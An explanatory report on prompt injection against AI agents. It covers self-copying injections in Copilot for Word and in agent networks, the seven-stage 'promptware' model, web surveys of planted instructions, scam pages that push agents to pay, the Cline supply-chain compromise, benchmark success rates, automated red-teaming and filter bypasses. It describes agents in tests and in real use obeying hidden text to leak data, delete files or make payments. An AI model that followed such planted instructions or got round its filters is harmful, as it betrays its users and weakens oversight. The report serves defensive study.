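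The system allowed no price below fifty cents. A minimum price limits the damage even after an attacker has control of the agent, but this one was so low that the shop would still have lost over 99% of the new item's value. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the results.

In an earlier case, from November 2024, someone talked an AI agent called Freysa into releasing about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Freysa was a public game in which people paid to send the agent messages and the winner kept the money, so it is hard to call the transfer a theft. Brodt and colleagues nonetheless count it as the first real financial loss, and it shows that a model with control of a wallet can fail to protect the money in it.

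### Manipulated recommendations, reputations and opinions

An attacker who wants to change what people believe needs the least access, because the model only has to read the attacker's text and write an answer. A job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV does this on a small scale, and a company might do the same to have an assistant recommend its products or disparage a rival's.

Users who act on the bad advice are harmed, and honest competitors lose sales without knowing why. The conventional equivalents are fake reviews and websites built to deceive search engines. A false claim that moves a share price could amount to securities fraud, but some of this conduct may not be criminal. Injection adds the assistant's authority to the deception, because a reader who might distrust a glowing review on an unfamiliar website sees only a summary by a product they use every day.

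In December 2024, researchers showed that hidden text on a web page could change the answers of ChatGPT's search feature. Brodt and colleagues include this among their shortest attacks, with two steps in which the text reached the model and the answer changed. Recommending something is an ordinary request, so the attacker didn't have to get the model past a refusal.

False figures may do more damage than a biased recommendation, because people copy them into other documents. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) gives the example of a market analysis from the internet that distorts a company's financial report. In the attack it describes, the report would then carry the injected instructions to the next document.

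### Attacks that copy themselves

A self-copying injection includes an instruction to repeat the injection in whatever the agent writes. The agent must be able to read text from outsiders and write something that another agent will read, such as an email or a shared file. The conventional equivalent is a computer worm, and anyone whose agent reads a copy is a potential victim. Copying earns the attacker nothing by itself, but an attacker who combines it with another crime can reach many victims from one planted text.

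Researchers demonstrated the idea in March 2024 with Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Morris II moved between email assistants by getting each one to copy it into outgoing messages. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* reported that the researchers had not tried it on a public email assistant and that nobody had seen it in the wild. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a different kind of prototype, malware that uses AI to learn as it spreads.

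In July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy showed that a prompt injection could copy itself between documents in a mainstream office product, Copilot for Word. In Måløy's description, quoted by Willison (2026), an attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later gives Copilot as source material for a new one. Copilot may then alter the new document and copy the hidden instructions into it. The new document can pass them on even if the original is gone. In the version reported in The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Copilot changed the figures. Måløy withheld the exact text of the instructions.

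Microsoft had trouble stopping the attack. Måløy reported it on 6 March, and in early April Microsoft released a redesigned editing feature that blocked the original wording. Måløy got through with different wording the same week, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. Microsoft upgraded the model behind the feature on 14 July, and Måløy defeated that fix a day later. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Måløy waited 144 days before publishing, while researchers usually wait 90. The attack still worked on the day Måløy disclosed it.

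The attack Måløy demonstrated is slower than the word "worm" may suggest. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* points out that opening or sharing an infected document was not shown to trigger the instructions, and that there was no public evidence of attacks on real organisations. Somebody has to use each document as a source for the next one, so the attack would spread only as fast as people create documents this way, though a popular template could spread it widely.

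*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), an August study by researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, examined what happens when agents pass text along without help from people. The researchers wrote self-copying text into one agent's standing instructions, and that agent then exchanged messages with a fresh agent. The software wiped both context windows after each meeting, so the text survived only if the new agent had saved it in its files. Agents that had saved it then met more fresh agents, and so on.

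The texts were written to make agents advertise a cryptocurrency, secretly tag a programmer's files, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. The researchers used a language model to revise the texts over many rounds, keeping those that spread best. All four kinds eventually spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth kind, meant to steal secrets, failed completely on Haiku but had some success on Gemini.

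If an infected agent passes the text on with probability p at each meeting, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each of them meets more than 1/p others. Agents that had saved the text in the file that loads into their system prompt passed it on 55% of the time, so two meetings per agent would be enough for the infection to grow. Agents that had saved it in some other file passed it on only 17% of the time, mostly because they never brought it up again, and would have needed about six meetings each.

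The researchers nearly eliminated infections by adding a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions that warned them about self-spreading ideas. The warning still worked when the researchers evolved new texts against it, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean their files. Goodside's warning to GPT-3 in 2022, by contrast, had done nothing. Improvements in models probably explain part of the difference, but a self-copying text also has to include an unusual instruction to reproduce it, which makes it easier to recognise. A planted request to forward a file has no such giveaway, so the result is only weak evidence about defences against ordinary prompt injection.

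The study also didn't test how an outsider would get the text into the first agent. When the researchers simulated a social network, the texts stopped spreading, because agents were less likely to act on posts than on direct messages and other posts diluted the text. The texts spread moderately on Gemini only when the researchers added a script that overwrote the agent's instructions, as conventional malware might. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, they found several attempts, but none that spread very successfully.

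OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September supplies part of the missing step. The text in its examples came from outside, in an email, a data file or a Slack message. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the behaviour in June, while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. In the mildest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. A hidden request in the email made the assistant change the language of its reply and copy the request into it. In another, the agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file.

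These examples come from simulations, and each shows a single agent making a copy, with no second agent picking it up. The email and file examples used test versions of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, but the Slack example used the larger GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw no sign of such attacks outside its training and testing. It has since made self-copying one of GPT-Red's goals, so that training for future models will include it.

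### Injection as the start of a longer intrusion

Brodt and colleagues think the name "prompt injection" understates these attacks. They propose the term "promptware" for text that makes a language model behave like malware. They divide such an attack into seven stages, and injection is only the first. Their list of cases gives the following totals.

| Stage | What happens | Cases, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
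| Initial access | The planted text enters the context window | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its refusals or other limits | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model works out which data and tools are within reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays somewhere the model will read it again | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the agent new instructions from outside | 2 |
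| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other applications, agents or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets data, money or some other result | 36 |

If they are right, a company that fails to block the injection still has several chances to stop the attack. It could, for example, require a person's approval before the agent saves anything to memory, or give the agent only the tools it needs for the current step. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers a chain of flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products, now patched, that combined data theft with lasting entries in the assistant's memory. Cleaning up after an attack like that is also harder, because deleting the original email would not remove the attacker's instructions.

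The case for longer intrusions is based on a trend toward attacks with more stages. None of the three attacks from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. Those add up to 22, but the paper also gives the total as 21 and, in its introduction, as at least 15. No attack had more than five stages.

The count of stages is generous, though. An email waiting in a mailbox qualifies as persistence because the assistant might retrieve it more than once, so EchoLeak has four stages even though it consisted of one email and one answer that leaked data. Researchers also have an incentive to publish more elaborate attacks than the last one demonstrated, and the products gained memory and tools over the period. The trend is therefore good evidence that longer attacks have become possible, but rather weak evidence that criminals are moving towards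 them.

Freysa is the only one of the 36 cases in which an outsider took someone else's money, and it involved only initial access, privilege escalation and the final transfer. So as of January 2026, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, and lateral movement had appeared in this collection only as demonstrations. In one demonstration, a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to operate devices in the home and to spy on the user through Zoom. In another, ChatGPT's memory held an instruction to keep checking a public web page for new commands.

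A criminal may not need most of these stages. An attacker who can run code on a victim's computer can switch to conventional malware, which does the same jobs more reliably, and most of the demonstrations that got that far did so. The seven stages seem most useful for assistants that can't run code, where the attacker has to do everything through the model. Brodt and colleagues offer the stages as an aid to thinking and accept that real attacks may skip or merge some.

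### Which crimes would people notice?

A victim can notice a loss without ever learning that prompt injection caused it, and reporters need to know both the loss and its cause to write the story. The crimes below are listed in their probable order of visibility, starting with the most visible.

| Rank | Crime | How a victim would find out | How reporters would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-copying attack | The same text turns up in many files or messages | Public warnings from suppliers and security companies |
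| 2 | Malicious code in popular software | Usually from a public warning | The warning, and project records that may show how the code got in |
| 3 | Theft of money or cryptocurrency | The money is missing | Complaints by victims, or public records of cryptocurrency transfers |
| 4 | Stolen data | A ransom demand, or possibly never | Breach notices, which may not explain the cause |
| 5 | Manipulated answers | Usually never | Their own tests, or a researcher's |

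The self-copying attack ranks first because it would have many victims at once and every copy would be evidence, assuming it does something people notice. If the instruction in a Word document only made an AI slightly change a few figures and pass the instruction on, it could circulate unnoticed for months, and the attack would rank near the bottom.

Malicious code ranks above stolen money because software developers investigate in public. When a popular component is compromised, they try to find out how, and the bug report that started the attack may still be online. Someone whose AI agent has paid a fraudster will notice sooner, but would probably report it to the bank, which may treat it as an ordinary disputed payment. A single very large theft would reverse that order, especially in cryptocurrency, where anyone can see the transfer.

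Whether the victim of a data theft finds out depends largely on the thief. An extortionist has to contact the victim, but a spy or a competitor would rather stay quiet. The victim may not notice the theft otherwise, because the AI agent's request for a file looks like any other request by the employee it works for.

Someone who gets a manipulated recommendation may end up with a slightly worse vacuum cleaner, but the answer looks like any other, and they have no missing money or files to investigate.

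## What has been found in real use?

Most searches for prompt injection in real use start with web pages, because anyone can read them. These searches find planted text, which is not enough to show that a crime took place. Published reports mix four kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Somebody put instructions for an AI where one might read them | Anyone who searches |
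| Obedience | An agent in real use followed the instructions | Whoever runs the agent and keeps its logs |
| Harm | A person or organisation ended up worse off | The victim, if the victim notices |
| Measured loss | Investigators traced a sum of money or a number of records to the injection | The victim's bank, insurer or investigators |

Researchers often copy planted text from a real page and test it on their own agent. If the agent obeys, that is stronger evidence than the planted text alone because it shows that a model can obey the text, but it doesn't show that any real user's agent has done so.

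### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

The most careful count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a study by academic and independent researchers rather than a security company. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They then checked the matches, because tutorials and news articles about the attack contain the same phrases.

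Fewer than half of the matches passed the check, leaving 12,075 planted texts on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, supplied another 3,312 texts, for a total of 15,387. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them all by apparent purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Planted texts |
|---|---|
| Making an AI produce nonsense, or disrupting it in some other way | 8,894 |
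| Keeping AI away from personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Exposing visitors that are really AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, a website or a person | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 |

The rows add up to more than the total because some texts had several purposes. Of the 13 texts meant to obtain secrets, nine were aimed at the model's system prompt. The disruptive texts included 157 with more dangerous commands, some of which would delete files or databases if an agent ran them.

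Most of these texts seem to come from a dispute between website owners and the companies that copy their pages. The owners themselves had planted about 81% of the texts from Common Crawl, often in parts of the page that browsers never display. An owner who hides a line asking AI systems to leave people's biographies alone is technically attempting prompt injection, but few people would call it an attack.

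There were also far fewer independent authors than texts. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of the texts. One template, which told models to return a fixed string forever, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, almost always once per host. That pattern points more to one operator or one piece of shared software than to many people writing the same text independently.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the texts worked. They picked 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The small open models did so most often, in 4.2% of runs, while the closed commercial models did so in five of 800 runs, or 0.6%.

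The page's format made a large difference. Small models followed the injected instructions 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, because removing the page's code also removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Rates were lower for pages with their code intact, but partly because those pages were so long that many runs failed. In six runs, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

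The 0.6% success rate is an average over many different texts, so it doesn't mean that a page visited by a thousand commercial agents will hijack six of them. A text that fails on a model once will probably fail on it again, while the few that work may work often. The test also involved no tools, so success usually meant a corrupted summary.

### Google's 32% rise

Google published a similar search in April 2026, using several of Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, which hold two to three billion pages each. Software first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious text by purpose, and people reviewed the results. The number classified as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

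If that growth continued, the number would triple in a year. But Google gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 50 texts to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also didn't say whether it had adjusted for the size of the snapshots, and a snapshot of three billion pages is 50% larger than one of two billion. The figure is decent evidence that malicious texts were becoming more common, but it doesn't reliably show how fast.

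Google was not very concerned about the texts. Many were pranks, attempts to win recommendations from AI assistants, or efforts to keep AI away. One website had text meant to send AI readers to a second page that never finished loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and hardly any sign of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Some sites had instructions to delete everything on the user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

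To study change over time, Khodayari and colleagues found older copies of the pages they had identified. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% had already contained an injection. Planted text can therefore last a long time, but this comparison can't establish whether the total is growing, because it leaves out every page whose owner had removed the text before October 2025.

### The security companies' cases

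The more alarming cases come from companies that sell protection, and their reports usually end by explaining which of their products block the threat. That commercial interest is a reason to compare the reports' headlines with their findings, but not to dismiss the reports, since the pages they describe are real.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a list of 12 cases of prompt injection in March 2026. The same report separately describes a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, which Unit 42 had first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. This is much closer to organised crime than a prank on a personal website is, because a fraudster wrote the instructions for a particular kind of AI in order to sell something.

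Unit 42 presented this as the first real-world "bypass" of an AI system for reviewing advertisements. Further down, it wrote that it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a reviewing system in use, so the evidence shows only that someone planted the text.

Several of the 12 cases on the list were less sinister. One website owner wanted AI visitors to print the word "cabbage" five million times, a job candidate had hidden a glowing assessment of themselves, and a spa wanted only positive reviews. Unit 42 rated each case by what its author seemed to want, so an instruction to delete a database counted as critical even on an obscure web page. The instruction could do damage only if it reached an agent with access to a database and permission to delete it. In Unit 42's wider data, 28.6% of texts were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 6.2% to trigger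 unauthorised payments, but the company didn't publish the totals behind these percentages.

Forcepoint, another security company, published ten examples in April in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Several look like jokes. One is an instruction to write a poem about corn, another is to mention cows repeatedly, and a third is labelled as AI "funnies". A fourth, which Sewani classed as an attempt to steal a secret key, also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking competition, so the page may have been part of a puzzle.

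Sewani concluded that in every case an AI agent reads the page and "a real-world action" follows, but he described no agent that had taken such an action. He also thought that similar wording on different websites pointed to organised tooling. The 54 templates suggest instead that people copy famous phrases from each other. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

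One page, which contained an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, appears on both Forcepoint's list of ten and Unit 42's list of 12, so adding the lists together would count it twice.

### Pages that ask agents for money

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes the clearest attempts at theft. Zscaler, which sells security products, found a website posing as the documentation for some Python software. Its owner had pushed it up the search results so that a programmer's agent might find it when looking for help with an error. Hidden text presented buying a $3 licence as the routine solution. The buyer could pay by card or with about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and would receive a fake licence key.

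People who visited the site saw the same demand for payment, so it was also a conventional scam. Zscaler connected the site to ten projects on GitHub, the code-sharing website, that led to similar pages. Unit 42 had already reported one of those pages, which offered running shoes. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media (*Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*) that the low prices might be deliberate, because small payments attract less suspicion and fit within the spending limits people set for their agents.

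Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments without a spending limit, to test whether it would pay. It ran the agent on 26 models, and four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler called its results "measurable real-world impact", but the test involved no real money and no victim.

The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet offers a better check, since anyone can look up its transfers. It had received payments, but for larger amounts than the page requested, so the money probably came from something else, possibly an earlier scam. The wallet therefore shows no clear sign that the page had victims, though it wouldn't show any who paid by card.

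Zscaler's other example was a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. A false recommendation like this could send someone to a site that steals from them, but Zscaler did not report any such case.

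OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, soon overstated these findings. Its summary states that the campaigns led agents to make unauthorised payments and resulted in financial losses. Zscaler had documented neither outside its own test. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, but a researcher who counted incidents in the database without opening the original report would record a loss that nobody has demonstrated.

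### Tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to advertise software for prompt injection. In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint described products it had seen on underground forums. The products generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, and subscriptions start at around $150 a month (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). One sample PDF contained instructions for an agent to send spreadsheets to the attacker, and a sample invitation contained instructions to upload information and then remove the evidence.

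Proofpoint considers the tools experimental and isn't sure how reliably agents would follow the instructions. An advertisement doesn't show that the product works or that anyone has used it on a target. Articles in August, including *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), covered the same research, not a second discovery.

Yaniv Miron, a researcher at Proofpoint, told Tarre that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection had come from research and speculation rather than real attacks. His statement carries some weight because Proofpoint would benefit from the impression that such attacks were common. Miron nevertheless expected more real attacks and urged defenders not to become complacent.

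The tools probably won't much change the skill an attacker needs, which was never great. They could have more effect on where attacks appear, because most of the tools put instructions into emails, files and calendars, where a search of public web pages would never find them.

### The Cline compromise

One case from early 2026 goes well beyond planted text. Cline is an open-source AI coding tool whose makers have celebrated five million installations. On 21 December 2025 they set up an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands. An intruder who took control of the agent could go on to obtain the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions.

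In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes finding the flaw in late December and reporting it privately on 1 January. Khan also emailed Cline that day, wrote to one of its developers a week later, and messaged its chief executive on 18 January. Khan emailed again on 7 February and received a ticket number. Khan disclosed the flaw publicly on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour.

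The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan passed the message on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced all of its credentials and found no unauthorised releases. But Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that its staff had deleted the wrong one of two tokens for npm, the service that distributes its command-line program, and the exposed token still worked.

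Early on 17 February, an unknown person used that token to publish a new version of the program. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

The damage was small. The altered version had about 4,000 downloads, according to a report quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The headline treats each download as a different computer, but one developer or automated testing system can download a program several times. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so at least some of the downloads had the intended effect.

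OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data. The versions of Cline that run inside code editors were unaffected. Still, the attacker had installed an agent with extensive access to victims' computers without their consent, and could have distributed password-stealing software instead. Willison (2026) criticised Cline for not dealing with the report promptly, and was thankful that the attacker had added only OpenClaw.

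### Was injection the way in?

Cline's account explains how an attacker could have used prompt injection to reach the token, but includes no record of anyone doing so. Khan called the bug-report agent the most obvious route but said it was unclear where the intruder actually started.

The best evidence comes from Michael Bargury, who investigated public records with an AI tool. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* describes a deleted bug report from 28 January that he recovered from an archive of GitHub activity. The report's title contained an injection, apparently copied from tests Khan had run in a public copy of Cline's project. The person who filed the report closed it five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly releases failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of tampering.

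The attacker didn't need Khan's article, which appeared almost two weeks after the bug report. Khan's tests had already revealed the method, and Cline had not responded or fixed the flaw.

Bargury first described the bug report as the "confirmed" way in. In a fuller account, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) expressed high confidence that the person behind the report had stolen the token and published the altered version. The public record contains no log of Cline's agent obeying the bug report, and nothing that connects the person who filed it with the release three weeks later. Khan's tests partly make up for the missing log, since the agent obeyed every time in a copy of the project.

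The intruder very probably got in through prompt injection. Otherwise, somebody must have obtained the same token another way in the same few weeks, while a documented attempt to get it by injection failed. The evidence is circumstantial, though. The planted text and the unwanted installations are well established, but the claim that the agent followed the text is an inference, and nobody has published a measured loss.

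The intruder may have been a bug hunter showing off a discovery rather than an ordinary criminal. Bargury thought the harmless extra software fitted that explanation. He also found that the same account had attacked a test project belonging to the software company New Relic a day earlier, by a method that didn't involve AI. If the intruder was demonstrating a discovery, it was still a real attack on the people affected, because they hadn't agreed to take part.

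### How much the record can show

Only a small share of web pages contain planted text, but examples are easy to find, and very few are meant to obtain money or secrets. Harm is much harder to find. Among the cases in these surveys and reports, only Cline's has identifiable victims of what was probably prompt injection, and none has a measured loss. The $47,000 from the Freysa game doesn't count as a loss because it was a prize.

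This is reasonable evidence that prompt injection was not causing frequent, large thefts of money by mid-2026, since researchers were looking for a case to publish. It is much weaker evidence about data theft, which is easier to miss.

Web surveys also miss the places a serious attacker would most likely use. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and most social media, and contains nobody's email or private documents. An EchoLeak attack, for instance, would have arrived in a single message to one employee. Even on the public web, a site can show one version of a page to an AI agent and another to an archive's crawler.

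The injections that Google and Khodayari and colleagues found may seem unsophisticated partly because of how they were searched for. Both teams began with phrases known from earlier injections, so they were most likely to find crude or copied attempts. An injection written as an ordinary business request might contain none of those phrases.

The strongest evidence that agents have obeyed injected instructions would come from the logs of the companies that run them, and those are private. Bargury could reconstruct the attack on Cline only because Cline's bug reports were public and an archive had kept a copy. If an intruder had used a bank's internal help desk in the same way, outsiders would have had no archive to search, and the bank would have had to find the cause itself and decide whether to publish it.

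## How well do current systems resist it?

The leading AI agents now resist most of the prompt injections that researchers try on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing report it published with Claude Fable 5.1, puts an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts at 1.0%. OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on almost the same set of attacks. Both figures date from September 2026.

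The two companies released newer models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better. But resistance doesn't improve with every version. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI noticed its GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. If a model behaves more carefully in tests than in ordinary use, published success rates will be too optimistic, but it isn't clear whether this affects prompt injection.

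### The test behind the figures

Both September figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models, and it builds the benchmark from attacks that work on several of them. The September version had about 1,800 attacks in 37 scenarios. In each scenario an agent does an ordinary job, such as writing code, using tools or operating a computer through its screen. It then comes across text meant to make it do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment.

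The score is the chance that at least one of a given number of attacks works, averaged over the scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5, which gives results on an earlier set of attacks.

| Model | July set, 1 attempt | July set, 15 attempts | September set, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
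| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% | – |

Attacks succeeded more often against both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the second version of the test, which included attacks from newer competitions. A change in the testing rules may explain part of the rise for Opus 5, but it can't explain the rise for Sol. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave on its general filters for dangerous requests, and these sometimes pass a request to an older, less resistant model, Opus 4.8. A low attack success rate measures resistance only to attacks people have already thought of, and it can go out of date within two months.

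The benchmark could be harder or easier than real attacks. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, so they are probably better than what most criminals would write. But none were written for the models in the table. Anthropic leaves out any model that the competitors had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This makes the comparison between models fair, but a criminal who knows which assistant a company uses can tailor an attack to it.

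The comparison between companies is also rough. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's prompt-injection filters, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra protection. OpenAI says the version of GPT-6 Astra in its own results had safeguards switched on.

The July figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show something else about how these attacks fail. A single attempt worked 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 would succeed with probability

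1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 38%

The measured figure was only 20.0%, so successes must cluster in some scenarios where attacks often succeed, while in others they rarely do. In September, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came from one kind of task, in which the agent operates a computer through its screen. An attacker who finds a weakness like this can keep using it, so the average over all scenarios understates the danger in the vulnerable ones.

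### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers have three main ways to protect an agent. They can train the model to ignore planted instructions, add filters to its inputs and outputs, or limit what the agent can do if an attack succeeds. The benchmark mostly measures the effect of training.

Wallace and colleagues' idea of ranking the system prompt above a web page works only if the model learns to apply the ranking under attack, and for that it needs many examples of attacks. People are slow to write good ones, so the company has automated the job with GPT-Red, the model that took control of the vending machine in OpenAI's office. During training, GPT-Red earns a reward for making any of a group of defending models fail. A defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red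 has to find new attacks, which OpenAI uses to train its products.

OpenAI reports large gains from this method. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of attack that imitates a model's own reasoning, much as Ye and colleagues' forgeries did. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI checked whether the model had just become more cautious and found that its ordinary abilities were unaffected.

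OpenAI's gains look smaller against attacks from outside the company. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, which use GPT-Red's attacks, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate for the same two models fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold improvement. Some of the gap could arise because OpenAI counts single attempts, while Gray Swan's figure covers 15.

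The measures are a less convincing explanation for why the three GPT-5.6 models ranked in opposite orders on OpenAI's and Gray Swan's tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives their failure rates in OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection as 2.94% for Luna, 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. On Gray Swan's July test, Luna did worst of the three, at 43.9%, and Sol did best.

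GPT-5.6 Sol also did barely better than GPT-5.5 on Gray Swan's July test, with 20.0% against 20.8%. Yet on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, Sol had a sixth as many failures as the company's best model of four months earlier. This fits Wang and colleagues' suspicion that models partly learn to recognise familiar attacks. Training does carry over somewhat, since GPT-6 Astra's threefold improvement was against attacks that outsiders wrote. But a developer's results against its own automated attacker are weak evidence of how a model will do against other attackers.

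### Filters on inputs and actions

A filter is a check that runs separately from the model. Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, uses two filters. One inspects the results of tool calls and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. The other checks each action the model requests and blocks those that seem dangerous.

Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both filters independently. If each missed one attack in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get through. But their mistakes may well be related, because a planted instruction that reads like an ordinary work request can look harmless when it comes in, and so can the action it produces. Aim's EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier for much the same reason.

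Filters can still make a very large difference. In 129 test environments, attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's May 2026 system card. The effect was much weaker in February, when Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on screen-based tasks. VentureBeat reported at the time that by the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The two tests used different models, tasks and numbers of attempts, so they don't show how much the filters improved between February and May, but they do show that a filter's effectiveness in one setting is a poor guide to its effectiveness in another.

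The usual alternative to filtering an agent's actions is to have a person approve them. Many coding agents ask the user for permission before a risky step, but users who see dozens of these requests a day tend to click yes. Willison (2026) describes an Anthropic study that measured this with 1,053 paid developers. Partway through each session, the researchers changed one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands.

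People paid to do somebody else's task may be less careful than they would be with their own files, so 13.6% could be too low for real users. The gap is large enough that auto mode would probably still do better. But it would let through 11% of clearly dangerous commands, and a careful attacker would avoid commands that look clearly dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans from 14 August. Researchers have since published ways to bypass it, and in a few runs of one such attack the filter blocked the agent's attempt to clean up.

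### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Training and filters both depend on a model judging text correctly. Some designs allow for its mistakes by using fixed rules in ordinary software to limit the damage.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, for example, is an optional ChatGPT setting that targets one part of the lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for people who face unusual risks, such as executives and security teams. In this mode, ChatGPT browses saved copies of web pages, so it makes no live request that could carry private data to an attacker's site. OpenAI also turns off some features whose safety it can't firmly guarantee, including the one that lets ChatGPT operate websites for the user.

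With the setting on, the user loses the newest version of a page and much of what makes an agent useful. The protection is also only partial, because a saved page contains the same planted text as the live one, so an attacker can still distort an answer. OpenAI has said that most people don't need the setting.

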